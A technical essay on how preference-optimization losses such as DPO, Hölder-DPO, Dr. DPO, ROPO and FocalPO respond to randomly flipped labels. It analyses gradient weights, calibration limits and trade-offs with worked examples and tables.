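Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that random label flips can make a model rank pairs wrongly under a wide class of convex losses, although a weight that cannot fall does not by itself prove that they will. Their theorem concerns boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules and adjusts one rule's weight at a time to reduce a loss. The loss must be convex and differentiable, never increase with the margin, slope downward at a margin of zero, and approach zero for large margins.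 For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that the booster learns from clean labels, but random flips keep its accuracy on that dataset at 50% or below.

The logistic loss meets these conditions, and a log-linear policy's margin is also a weighted sum, so the construction also applies to DPO. Suppose a policy has two adjustable coefficients, β is 1, and the dataset contains many copies of four pairs, two of which have the same v. Flipping the labels on 10% of the copies of each pair gives the following optimum.

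| Pair | v under the correct label | Margin at DPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.45 |
| B | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.98 |
| C and D | (0.02, −0.02) | −0.14 |

A positive first coefficient is enough to rank all four pairs correctly, and DPO does so on clean labels. With flips, the optimal coefficients are about 2.45 and 9.27, and the policy ranks C and D backwards even though 90% of each pair's labels are correct. B pushes up the second coefficient, so C and D need a large first coefficient to offset it. The flipped copies of A cause the reversal by stopping the first coefficient from growing. They make up a tenth of that pair's copies but hold 56% of its weight. The reversal could not happen if the policy were flexible enough to fit each pair separately.

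The theorem does not cover the other losses, but one can work out their optima on the same data. Robust DPO with c = 0.1 ranks all four pairs correctly because its average loss equals the clean DPO loss. Conservative DPO with c = 0.1 ranks C and D backwards even when no labels are flipped, because its loss on clean data equals DPO's loss at a 10% flip rate. IPO also gets C and D wrong with or without flips, because it pushes all four margins toward the same target. The hinge loss ranks all four pairs correctly on clean labels but gets C and D wrong when 10% of labels are flipped.

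The theorem proves that bad datasets exist but doesn't show that they are common. For example, when clusters are tight and well separated, Im and Li's guarantee for early training holds despite random flips, for IPO and SLiC as well as DPO. Long and Servedio extended their result to boosters that stop early, but early stopping would help DPO in the example above. DPO's first step raises the first coefficient about 18 times as much as the second, so the policy ranks all four pairs correctly at first and reverses C and D only later. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks that can learn features to separate the conflicting pairs, and it doesn't guarantee that a non-convex loss would do better.

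## Losses whose weight falls back towards zero

Only a loss that is not convex in the margin can give extreme disagreement less weight than moderate disagreement. Several published losses for preference pairs do this, at least in part. They depend on the margin through p = σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

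w(m) = −(dℓ/dp) · p(1 − p).

DPO's loss is −log p, whose slope in p is −1/p. The weight is the size of this slope times p(1 − p), which gives 1 − p, so it approaches 1 as p approaches zero. If a loss's slope grows more slowly than 1/p as p approaches zero, the weight falls back to zero.

| Loss | Weight w(m) | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
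| Sigmoid | p(1 − p) | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)² | 0.002 | 0.066 | 0.375 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | p^(1/β′)(1 − p) / average of p^(1/β′) | 0.020 | 0.119 | 0.282 | 0.119 | 0.020 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | [4α/(1 + α)²](1 − p)(1 + αp) | 0.306 | 0.585 | 0.996 | 0.396 | 0.066 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p) | 0.642 | 0.708 | 0.466 | 0.118 | 0.018 |
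| Flip-aware likelihood, ε = 0.1 | (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p) | 0.124 | 0.430 | 0.400 | 0.104 | 0.016 |

The Dr. DPO row uses an average p of 0.886, which is the pooled model's value at M = 4 with 10% of labels flipped. The next table shows the flipped pairs' share of the total weight under the same model.

| Loss | Weight at m = −4, relative to m = 0 | Flipped pairs' share at M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
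| DPO | 1.96 | 86% |
| FocalPO | 1.38 | 80% |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 0.31 | 46% |
| ROPO | 0.31 | 34% |
| Sigmoid | 0.07 | 10% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.07 | 10% |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.005 | 10% |

The share depends on the ratio of the weight at −4 to the weight at +4. ROPO and the flip-aware likelihood reduce a flipped pair's weight equally, relative to the start of training, but ROPO leaves more weight on the clean pairs.

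### Symmetric losses

The sigmoid loss is ℓ = 1 − p, the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. Its slope in p is −1, so its weight is p(1 − p). The loss is a smooth version of counting the pairs the model ranks wrongly, and no pair's loss can exceed 1.

The sigmoid loss is symmetric: its values at m and −m sum to 1. Flipping a label therefore reverses the pair's gradient without changing its length at any margin, whereas under DPO this holds only at the start of training. With a flip rate of ε, the expected gradient stays 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient, so flips slow training but on average do not change its direction.

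Nishimori and colleagues prove that random flips never change which of two reward functions has the lower expected symmetric loss. This holds even for a model too simple to fit each pair separately. In the earlier four-pair example, where a 10% flip rate made DPO rank two of the pairs backwards, those flips would not change which coefficients minimize the sigmoid loss.

The argument requires every pair to have the same flip rate. If pair i has its own rate εᵢ, its expected gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2εᵢ, so the noisiest pairs lose the most influence and the best compromise between pairs can change. Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses also handle one-sided errors, such as an annotator favoring GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, and show that such errors are equivalent to uniform flips at the average error rate. But this equivalence holds only if the order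 of the two responses carries no information about the pair. Their own example does not meet this condition if GPT-4's answer always comes first.

Suppose GPT-4's answer is the worse one in 60% of pairs, and annotators wrongly prefer it in 40% of those. Only 24% of all labels are wrong, but 64% favor GPT-4. A model that can learn only which source to prefer would choose GPT-4 under the noisy labels and the other source under the clean ones, with either a symmetric loss or DPO. Symmetry protects against flips that are unrelated to the content of the pair, but these flips consistently favor GPT-4.

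If the weight of a symmetric loss vanishes at large positive margins, it must also vanish at large negative ones. The ramp loss is another example, with a constant weight between two margins on either side of zero and zero weight beyond them.

### Hölder-DPO in theory and in code

Minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded preferences and the model's probabilities. Fujisawa and colleagues replace that divergence with the Hölder divergence, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the case γ = 0. For γ above zero, a flipped pair's contribution to the influence function gains a factor of p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded preference. The pair's weight is then proportional to p^γ(1 − p), which goes to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong.

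The member of the family that they use, the density power divergence, contains an integral of p^(1+γ) over all possible preference pairs. Nobody can compute this integral for a language model, so the code replaces it with an average over the training pairs:

ℓ = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

The slope in p is −γ(1 + γ)p^(γ−1)(1 − p), which gives the weight γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². The approximation adds a second factor of 1 − p. This factor does not change the limit under extreme disagreement, so the implemented loss still redescends, but it makes the weight of well-learned pairs fall much faster. Fujisawa and colleagues call the approximation coarse and list it among the method's limitations.

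At γ = 2, the default used throughout Hölder-DPO's main experiments, the approximation also makes the loss symmetric. The weight becomes 6p²(1 − p)², which is the same at m and −m, and the loss becomes 2p³ − 3p², whose values at the two margins always add up to −1. The implemented loss therefore tolerates uniform random flips for the same reason as the sigmoid loss. Neither the theoretical weight p²(1 − p) nor the implemented loss at any other value of γ has this symmetry.

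The weight peaks at p = γ/(γ + 2). Raising γ to 8 moves the peak to a margin of about 1.4, where the model already ranks the pair as labeled, and gives pairs at the start of training only about 15% of the maximum weight.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate the flip rate and to locate the flipped pairs. They estimate the clean fraction of the dataset as

(average of p) × (sum of p^γ) / (sum of p^(1+γ)),

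then mark the pairs with the lowest p as mislabeled until the marked share matches the estimated flip rate. If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the formula returns exactly the clean fraction. A less certain model underestimates the noise. With γ = 2 and 20% of labels flipped, the estimated flip rate is 12% if the model gives correct labels a probability of 75%, 18% at 90% and 20% at 99%.

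The estimator can also give a positive flip rate when no label is flipped. For example, it gives 17% if half of the dataset consists of close calls with p = 0.5 and the model is certain of the rest. The estimator assumes that the true model gives flipped labels a negligible probability, which is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but less so for pairs on which careful annotators would disagree.

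### Dr. DPO and the dispute over its weight

Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, changes how the losses of different pairs combine. DPO averages log p over the data, whereas Dr. DPO minimizes

−β′ log E[p^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over the dataset and β′ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives each pair the weight

w = (1 − p) · p^(1/β′) / E[p^(1/β′)].

The 1 − p comes from DPO, and the fraction reduces the weight of pairs whose labels have low probability under the model. As β′ grows, the fraction approaches 1 for every pair and the method becomes DPO.

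At β′ = 1, the recommended default, the Dr. DPO loss is −log E[p]. Both this loss and the average sigmoid loss fall exactly when the average p rises, so over a full dataset they have the same minimizers, and the denominator affects only the size of the steps. At this setting, Dr. DPO therefore tolerates uniform random flips as the sigmoid loss does, although Wu and colleagues derived it differently.

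They illustrate the method with a clean pair whose log p is −0.1 and a flipped pair whose log p is −1. With β′ = 0.1, the fractions are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect. The default is much milder, with fractions of 1.42 and 0.58. After multiplication by 1 − p, the flipped pair still has 2.7 times the weight of the clean one, compared with 6.6 times under DPO. A log p of −1 is only a moderate disagreement with the label, so the flipped pair's weight has not fallen far.

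Fujisawa and colleagues state that Dr. DPO does not redescend and that a flipped pair's weight approaches the same non-zero limit as under DPO. This contradicts the formula above. If p goes to zero for the flipped pair while the clean pairs keep a reasonable average, only the numerator vanishes, so the flipped pair's weight goes to zero.

The disagreement comes from the denominator. In both the proof by Fujisawa and colleagues and the derivation by Wu and colleagues, the gradient contains an average over all the contaminated data. But the theorem that the proof supports divides by an average over the flipped pairs alone. If all flipped pairs have the same p, the fraction equals 1 and only DPO's weight is left. The table compares the two calculations at β′ = 1, when a tiny share of the pairs are flipped and the clean pairs have a margin of 4.

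| Margin of the flipped pair | Weight, averaging over the whole dataset | Weight, averaging over flipped pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.107 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

The whole-dataset average is the correct one because an influence function describes the limit in which the contaminated fraction goes to zero. In that limit, the average over the contaminated data becomes the average over the clean data. Dr. DPO therefore redescends by Fujisawa and colleagues' definition, and their claim that no earlier variant of DPO does so is mistaken. The weight falls faster when β′ is smaller. At a margin of −4, the weight is 0.13 for β′ = 2 and 0.0003 for β′ = 0.5.

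In practice, the code averages over a batch rather than the dataset, so the other calculation has a limited role. In a batch that contains only flipped pairs with similar margins, the fractions are all close to 1 and the pairs keep their DPO weights. In a batch of one pair, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and the loss is exactly DPO's. These cases matter when memory limits force developers to process a few pairs at a time and add up the gradients, because the logarithm then applies to each small group separately. With groups of four and a flip rate of 40%, about 2.6% of the groups would contain only flipped pairs.

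The name Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", is misleading about how the method works. Ordinary distributionally robust optimization trains the model on the reweighting of the data, within some distance of the original, that gives the highest average loss. This protects against difficult cases being more common in use than in training. Wu and colleagues instead choose the reweighting that maximizes the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. This is the most favorable reweighting available, although they call it a worst case, and it emphasizes the pairs that the model already fits.

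In their two-pair example with β′ = 0.1, the ordinary method would give nearly all the weight to the flipped pair. In general, it multiplies DPO's weight by a factor proportional to p^(−1/β′), so at β′ = 1 the weight grows like e^(−m) and reaches 55 times its starting value at a margin of −4. This would make the problem of flipped pairs far worse. The theoretical guarantee for Dr. DPO has the same reversed sign. Wu and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal reweighting, but their proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. The loss itself is still a sensible response to flipped labels because it favors low-loss pairs.

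### ROPO's floor and FocalPO's slow decline

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO's weight directly, by multiplying DPO's weight by 1 + αp and scaling the product so that its maximum is 1:

w = [4α/(1 + α)²] (1 − p)(1 + αp).

Integrating this weight gives a mixture of two losses: 4α/(1 + α)² times the DPO loss plus 4α²/(1 + α)² times the sigmoid loss. At α = 14, the value used in the main experiments, the coefficients are 0.25 and 3.48. The sigmoid part dominates near a margin of zero. Under extreme disagreement it fades and the DPO part remains, so the weight falls only to the DPO coefficient. This floor is about 0.5 for α = 6 and 0.12 for α = 30, and it stays above zero for any finite α.

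ROPO's loss is therefore bounded but not redescending by the strict definition. Liang and colleagues deliberately keep some of the DPO loss because it leads to less extreme probabilities and may suit clean labels.

Between rounds of training, the full method also drops the pairs with the highest losses (20% of all pairs in the main experiments), which sets their weights to zero. For a given model, sorting by the DPO loss or by ROPO's selects the same pairs, because both losses fall steadily as the margin rises. Liang and colleagues found a larger share of flipped pairs among the highest losses under ROPO than under DPO, and this difference must therefore have come from how the two losses had shaped the margins during training.

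To avoid losing the prompts of the dropped pairs, the method samples new responses from the model and pairs them with the original responses. It always labels the original response as better, then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss. This can introduce new wrong labels if the model's responses have become better than those in the dataset.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, had a different motive. Earlier work had found that DPO rarely corrects the pairs that a model ranks wrongly before training, despite the weight it gives them, so they moved the emphasis to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Their starting point was focal loss, a method from computer vision that multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ to concentrate on difficult examples. They reversed the sign of the exponent, found that training often failed numerically, and replaced the factor with p^γ:

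ℓ = −p^γ log p.

The FocalPO paper presents p^γ as an approximation to (1 − p)^(−γ), but the two behave differently for small p. With the original factor, the weight approaches 1 under extreme disagreement, as it does under DPO. At γ = 0.05 and a margin of −4, the weight is 0.98 with the original factor and 0.64 with p^γ. The decline in FocalPO's weight therefore comes from the approximation.

Liu and colleagues describe the weight as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero. At their setting of γ = 0.05, the formula gives a peak weight of 0.71 at a margin of about −2.2, and the weight stays above its starting value of 0.47 until the margin falls to about −6.9. Many flipped pairs would therefore still gain weight during training, though less than under DPO.

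The weight also changes sign. The factor 1 + γ log p is negative when p is below e^(−1/γ), and training on such a pair moves the model away from the pair's label. At γ = 0.05, this happens below a margin of about −20. The weight reaches its lowest value, about −0.14, near a margin of −40 and then returns to zero. For Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a margin of −20 would require a log-ratio gap of −2,000, and the sign change is unlikely to matter. A larger γ would be riskier. At γ = 1, the weight is negative for every margin below −0.54, so training would work against the label even when the model only mildly favors the rejected response.

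### A likelihood that allows for flips

The losses so far reduce the weight of strong disagreement by design. One can also derive a declining weight from an explicit model of the errors. For random flips at rate ε, such a model gives the exact loss that conservative DPO bounds from above:

ℓ = −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

Its weight, which goes to zero under extreme disagreement, is

w = (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

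The formula is easier to interpret after a little algebra. Let c be the probability that the label is correct, given what the model believes about the pair. By Bayes' rule,

c = (1 − ε)p / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p), and the weight simplifies to w = c − p.

At a margin of −4 and a flip rate of 10%, c is 0.142 and p is 0.018, so the weight, c − p, is 0.124. Conservative DPO would give the pair the same weight if its smoothing constant were 1 − c. However, it smooths every label by the same amount, whereas the exact likelihood smooths each label according to how doubtful it is.

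The weight is highest at a margin of −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −1.1 at a flip rate ε of 10% and −2.3 at 1%. Disagreement with the label counts mainly as the model's mistake until the margin falls below this point, and then increasingly as a mistake in the label. The flip rate therefore determines where the weight starts to fall, whereas in ROPO, FocalPO and Hölder-DPO the developer sets that point through a constant with no direct meaning. The loss becomes DPO's as ε approaches zero. Its weight becomes proportional to p(1 − p) as ε approaches one half, so the sigmoid loss is the limiting case for very noisy labels.

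### Estimating the reliability of each label

With a single flip rate, the loss gives two pairs with the same margin the same weight, even if one label came from a careful annotator and the other from a careless one. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend the flip-aware likelihood by estimating reliability from the data.

RE-PO uses expectation–maximization, a standard technique for models with hidden variables. It alternates between computing the probability c that each label is correct and training the policy with c as the weight on each label. If the loss included only the recorded label and left out the reversed one, the weight would be c(1 − p). This weight also goes to zero under extreme disagreement, and at a margin of −4 it is 0.139, compared with 0.124 when the reversed label is included.

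FA-DPO, the method proposed in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replaces the shared rate ε with a separate rate for each pair. According to Luo and colleagues, a logistic regression predicts this rate from features of the pair, and the estimates are consistent only if that regression is correct. This could address the one-sided errors on which symmetric losses fail, provided the features capture the annotators' bias. *PLC-DPO* uses a fixed formula to turn a pair's margin into probabilities that the pair is clean, flipped or tied, then mixes the corresponding losses. The loss for every pair therefore gives some weight to the reversed label, even when the model and the annotator agree.

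Luo and colleagues avoid this in reliability-weighted DPO. Each pair has its own reliability ρ between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded label is ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − p). This is the flip-aware likelihood with ε = 1 − ρ for that pair alone, so the gradient weight is

w = (2ρ − 1)p(1 − p) / (1 − ρ + (2ρ − 1)p).

The weight equals DPO's weight at ρ = 1 and zero at ρ = 1/2. It is negative below 1/2, and at ρ = 0 it equals −p, so the pair trains the model on the reversed label.

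Because each pair has its own free parameter ρ, the model could fit any label by adjusting ρ. The method therefore adds a penalty for departing from full reliability. The penalty rises at first and then levels off. Pairs whose labels match the model's preference, or contradict it only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1. Once a pair's reliability falls below a saturation value, lowering it further adds no penalty, and the next update sets it to zero.

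Suppose the method starts lowering a label's reliability at one standard deviation of disagreement, and the saturation value is 0.5. If the policy stays fixed, the reliability of a pair with a disagreement of three standard deviations drops from 1 to 0.67, then to 0.44, then to 0, at which point its label is reversed. The procedure starts from an ordinary DPO fit because the likelihood cannot distinguish a model with mostly correct labels from the opposite model with mostly reversed ones.

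Whether the weight falls back towards zero depends on the form of the penalty. R3M, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, adds an adjustable shift to each margin and a penalty of λ per unit of shift. For a strongly disputed pair, the best shift raises the margin until the DPO weight has fallen to λ. The resulting weight is the smaller of 1 − p and λ, a cap like the one in Huber's estimator, so a flipped pair keeps the weight λ however extreme the disagreement becomes. If the penalty instead levels off as the shift grows, the weight can fall below λ.

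Luo and colleagues also point out that all margins grow in magnitude as the policy becomes more confident, so a fixed threshold on raw margins, such as −3, would flag more and more pairs as unreliable. They therefore divide the margins by a robust estimate of their spread before updating the reliabilities, which also removes the effect of β. The sigmoid loss, Hölder-DPO, ROPO and FocalPO do not rescale the margins this way, so the point where their weights start to decline depends on β and on how long the model has trained.

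### Capping the loss

Winsorized DPO (2026) limits the loss of individual pairs. Winsorizing replaces values beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself. Capping the loss makes it flat beyond the cutoff, so pairs there contribute no gradient, whereas capping the weight would leave every strongly disputed pair with the maximum weight.

If a plain cap limits DPO's loss to 3, for example, pairs with margins above about −2.9 train exactly as under DPO. Below that margin, the weight drops abruptly from 0.95, nearly its maximum, to zero, so a small change in the policy can remove or restore almost all of a flipped pair's weight. The sigmoid loss and the flip-aware likelihood reduce the weight gradually, but they also take some weight away from correctly labeled pairs.

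## What is lost when strong disagreement is ignored

A redescending loss gives very little weight to pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label, on the assumption that the label is wrong. Sometimes the label is right and the model is wrong, so the loss downweights a pair the model needs to learn from. The gradient weight w(m) depends only on the margin, so correctly labeled and mislabeled pairs with the same margin get the same weight. Most of these losses also make the model too confident about pairs on which annotators disagree.

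### Wrong labels and wrong models

Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and the model confidently misranks a fraction h of all pairs, independently of the flips. Flipped pairs then make up about 84% of the strong disagreements if h is 2%, 50% if h is 10%, and 31% if h is 20%. They are the majority of strong disagreements only when h is below the flip rate.

When a model strongly disagrees with a label, the model is often wrong. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data with 10 to 30 percent of labels flipped, then flagged the pairs where the model clearly preferred the response labeled as worse. After two epochs, only 24 to 50 percent of the flagged pairs were deliberate flips, though some of the others probably had wrong labels to begin with. Cho and colleagues compared their flip scores with an independent reward model's preferences on unflipped pairs. In 78 percent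 of comparisons, a pair whose label disagreed with the reward model had a higher flip score than one whose label agreed with it. So disagreement does provide information about the label, although two models can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether high-loss pairs are mislabeled. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. Training on the high-loss pairs made models worse, and reversing the labels of the 40% with the highest losses did not help. They conclude that label errors are not the main cause. But reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than about half of them are wrong. Reversing a group with 30% wrong labels would leave 70% wrong, so the test could miss many label errors.

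Their comparison of model sizes is better evidence that many of these pairs are correct but hard. When they added pairs from lowest to highest loss, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the first 64% of the data and a 14-billion-parameter model with the first 81%. If the additional pairs were simply mislabeled, there would be no obvious reason for the larger model to benefit from them.

### A hard pair under different losses

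Suppose a model has learned from most of its training data to favor longer answers. In one group of correctly labeled pairs, the short answer is right and the long one contains an invented fact. Training on the rest of the data has already pushed the margin on these pairs down to −4.

The table shows how quickly each loss corrects the mistake. To make the comparison fair, each loss uses a learning rate at which one step raises the margin from zero to 0.1. The other pairs have no further effect.

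| Loss | Margin after 25 steps | Steps needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0 | 25 |
| Flip-aware likelihood, ε = 0.1 | −2.8 | 51 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | −3.2 | 74 |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | −3.8 | 156 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | −4.0 | 1,083 |

By the time DPO has corrected the pairs, Hölder-DPO has raised their margin by only about 0.01. The same slowness protects the model from a flipped pair with a margin of −4. In a real run, the other pairs would keep pulling the margin down, so these pairs might never recover under a redescending loss.

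Ignoring pairs with strong disagreement matters less if DPO would not have corrected them anyway, which was Liu and colleagues' reason for designing FocalPO. Gao, Li and colleagues found that dropping the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, by 9 to 16 percent over DPO. Ignoring hard pairs seems to have helped models of the size they tested. But the useful share of the data grew with model size, so more capable models may lose more when hard pairs are ignored.

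*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pairs whose responses have close quality scores. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 such pairs did worse than models trained on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps. The paper still argues against discarding the close pairs, because they can be informative if training handles them properly.

### The margin at which each loss settles

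The second cost concerns calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Take a group of comparable pairs that the model treats alike, and suppose a fraction q of the recorded labels favor the first response. Let u be the margin of the first response over the second. Pairs that favor the first response push u up with weight w(u), and the rest push it down with weight w(−u). The two sides balance when

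w(−u)/w(u) = q/(1 − q).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is logit(q), the log-odds of the majority label if q is above one half. Under DPO the ratio on the left is σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, so the margin u settles at logit(q) and the model's probability equals q. Qu and colleagues extend this limit to fixed weights. If labels for the first response get weight g⁺ and labels for the second get weight g⁻, the margin settles at logit(q) + log(g⁺/g⁻).

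The limits for Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO below are calculations from the published formulas, not results from the papers. Dr. DPO multiplies each DPO weight by p^k, where k = 1/β′, and divides by an average that is the same for all pairs. At margin u, labels that agree with the model therefore gain a factor of e^(ku) over labels that disagree. The balance condition becomes u = logit(q) + ku, which gives

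u = logit(q)/(1 − k) for k below 1.

The model's own confidence adds to the weight of the labels it agrees with, and this makes it more confident still. The implemented Hölder-DPO weight is proportional to p^γ(1 − p)², so the ratio is e^((2 − γ)u) and the margin settles at

u = logit(q)/(2 − γ) for γ below 2.

| Loss | Learned probability, q = 60% | q = 75% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 75% | 90% |
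| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are the default settings. At k = 1 or γ = 2, the ratio is 1 at every margin, so the two sides balance only if q is exactly one half. Otherwise, the margin grows without limit towards the majority label. Liang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the sigmoid loss, which is minimized by assigning probability 1 to any response that more than half of annotators prefer. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss can recover the true probabilities or the sizes of the rewards.

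With a symmetric loss, no value of β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference when a majority of annotators, however slim (say, 60 to 40), prefers one response. DPO has this problem only when the recorded labels are unanimous, which is the case that motivated IPO.

Training usually stops long before that. With the step size used above, a model trained with the sigmoid loss for 100 steps on the whole group assigns a probability of 83% to a 60% preference and 96% to a 90% preference. Weak and strong preferences still differ, but by much less than in the labels.

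Whether ignoring strong disagreement matters depends on what the policy is for. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the implicit rewards rank all responses correctly, the policy has a higher expected reward than the reference policy. A symmetric loss therefore still improves on the reference policy, given unlimited data that covers every pair of responses. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is, or what happens to answers that a sizable minority prefers.

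### Getting stuck on the wrong side

Above k = 1 or γ = 2, the balance point still exists, but it is unstable and negative, so it favours the minority label. A margin above it grows towards the majority label, and a margin below it keeps falling.

With q = 0.6 and k = 2, the majority and minority pushes balance at a margin of −0.41. Suppose other pairs have pushed the group's margin to −1. The weights are then proportional to 0.053 for each majority label and 0.144 for each minority label. The majority pushes the margin up with a force proportional to 0.6 × 0.053 = 0.032, but the minority pushes it down with 0.4 × 0.144 = 0.057. The margin keeps falling, so the model increasingly favors the answer that most annotators rejected.

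When the majority is larger, the margin has to start further below zero to be trapped. At q = 0.9 and k = 2, it has to start below −2.2. But the threshold moves towards zero as k rises. Wu and colleagues illustrate Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.1, which makes k 10. The threshold is then −0.05 for a 60% majority and −0.24 for a 90% majority, so almost any early mistake would be permanent unless other pairs corrected it.

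For Hölder-DPO with γ = 6, the corresponding thresholds are −0.10 and −0.55. Yet Fujisawa and colleagues found no sign of harm in this range. With 40% of labels flipped in a sentiment task, average reward was 0.942 at γ = 2 and between 0.945 and 0.956 at γ = 4, 6 and 8. Trapping is unlikely in this task because a single rule (prefer the more positive text) decides every pair, and the researchers had removed pairs with small reward gaps. The result is therefore weak evidence about data in which different kinds of pairs pull the model in different directions.

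### A loss can redescend and stay calibrated

A redescending loss can stay calibrated. The balance condition involves only the ratio of the weights at u and −u, so multiplying a weight by any factor that is the same at both margins leaves the limit unchanged. With Hölder-DPO at γ = 1, for example, the loss redescends and the model still learns q. Its weight, 2p(1 − p)², is DPO's weight times 2p(1 − p), which is the same at both margins. The loss is the squared error (1 − p)², known in forecasting as the Brier score, minus a constant.

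The miscalibration of Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 comes from the approximation in its code. If the code instead summed over the two possible labels of each pair, the loss at γ = 2 would be 3(1 − p)² − 1, which is again the Brier score. But it would lose the symmetry that makes the implemented loss robust to random flips. Training with the Brier score, like training with DPO, fits the model to the noisy frequency q rather than the clean probability P.

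The flip-aware likelihood does better if its flip rate is correct. It fits the probability of the recorded label, ε + (1 − 2ε)p, to q, so the model learns

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With P at 90% and a flip rate of 20%, q is 74%, and the formula gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. The model therefore recovers the clean probability even though the weight goes to zero under extreme disagreement. There is also no unstable balance point, so a group of pairs that starts on the wrong side eventually returns, though slowly.

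If the assumed flip rate is wrong, the learned probability is wrong too. In the same example, an assumed rate of 10% gives a probability of 80%, which only partly corrects the shrinkage, and an assumed rate of 25% gives 98%. Above 26%, the formula gives a probability greater than 1, so the margin grows without limit. Robust DPO makes the same errors, but the flip-aware weight at least fades as the margin grows.

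Luo and colleagues simulated preferences with known coefficients to measure how much accuracy is lost by assuming flips that are not there. Without any flips, the flip-aware likelihood had a relative error of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, the flip-aware likelihood was more accurate, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.56 for DPO. The methods differed mostly in how strong they estimated the preferences to be. Under random flips, they all came about equally close to the right direction, so they would rank responses about equally well.

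A 74% majority can arise from a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped or from a 74% preference with no flips, and no loss can give the right answer in both cases from these labels alone. Under Qu and colleagues' formula, majority labels should get 3.2 times the weight of minority labels in the first case and equal weight in the second. The flip rate can be estimated from very clear pairs, where nearly all opposing labels are flips, but the estimate applies to close calls only if flips are equally common there. Luo and colleagues point out that only close calls show how strong preferences are, and that a flip there looks just like an ordinary difference of opinion.

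Dr. DPO can approximate the correction without an explicit flip rate. When 20% of the labels are flipped, setting β′ to about 1.9 turns the observed 74% majority back into the true 90%. With the same setting, a true preference of 60% comes out as 62% and one of 99% as 94%, which is much closer to the true values than DPO gets. On clean data, however, this setting would turn 60% into 70% and 90% into 99%, so a developer still has to know roughly how noisy the labels are to choose β′.

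### Ways to limit the cost

Starting from the reference policy, where every margin is zero, can help prevent trapping. The policy then learns the majority label unless something else first pushes the margins of its pairs below the threshold. This does not help the group of short answers described above, because other pairs lowered their margins.

Starting with ordinary DPO gives such pairs a better chance, because DPO keeps trying to raise their margins however low they fall. This approach fails if the flips follow a pattern. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of flips all favor the same wrong criterion. DPO learns part of that criterion, and their method, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near it. Methods that reverse suspicious labels can also do more damage than methods that ignore them, since reversing a hard but correct pair trains the model on the wrong answer,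 while ignoring it only wastes the pair. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, tuning on clean validation data mostly led to lower weights rather than reversals, because reversing a few correct labels hurt more than reversing a flipped one helped.

Mixing in some of the DPO loss, as ROPO does, makes the probabilities less extreme, which Liang and colleagues think could help prevent discrimination against minorities. It also prevents trapping, because it leaves only one balance point. It improves calibration less, since a 60% preference still becomes 88% at α = 14 and 80% at α = 6. In their tests, smaller values of α worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization, which they consider more objective and more sensitive to noise.

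Another option is to use a robust loss only to find suspicious pairs, remove them, and train with DPO on the rest. Fujisawa and colleagues report that this worked better than training with Hölder-DPO on the uncleaned data. DPO then applies its full correction to every hard pair that the filter keeps. But the filter, like the weight, can't distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones. It may also discard a useful prompt because its label is wrong, and Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination.

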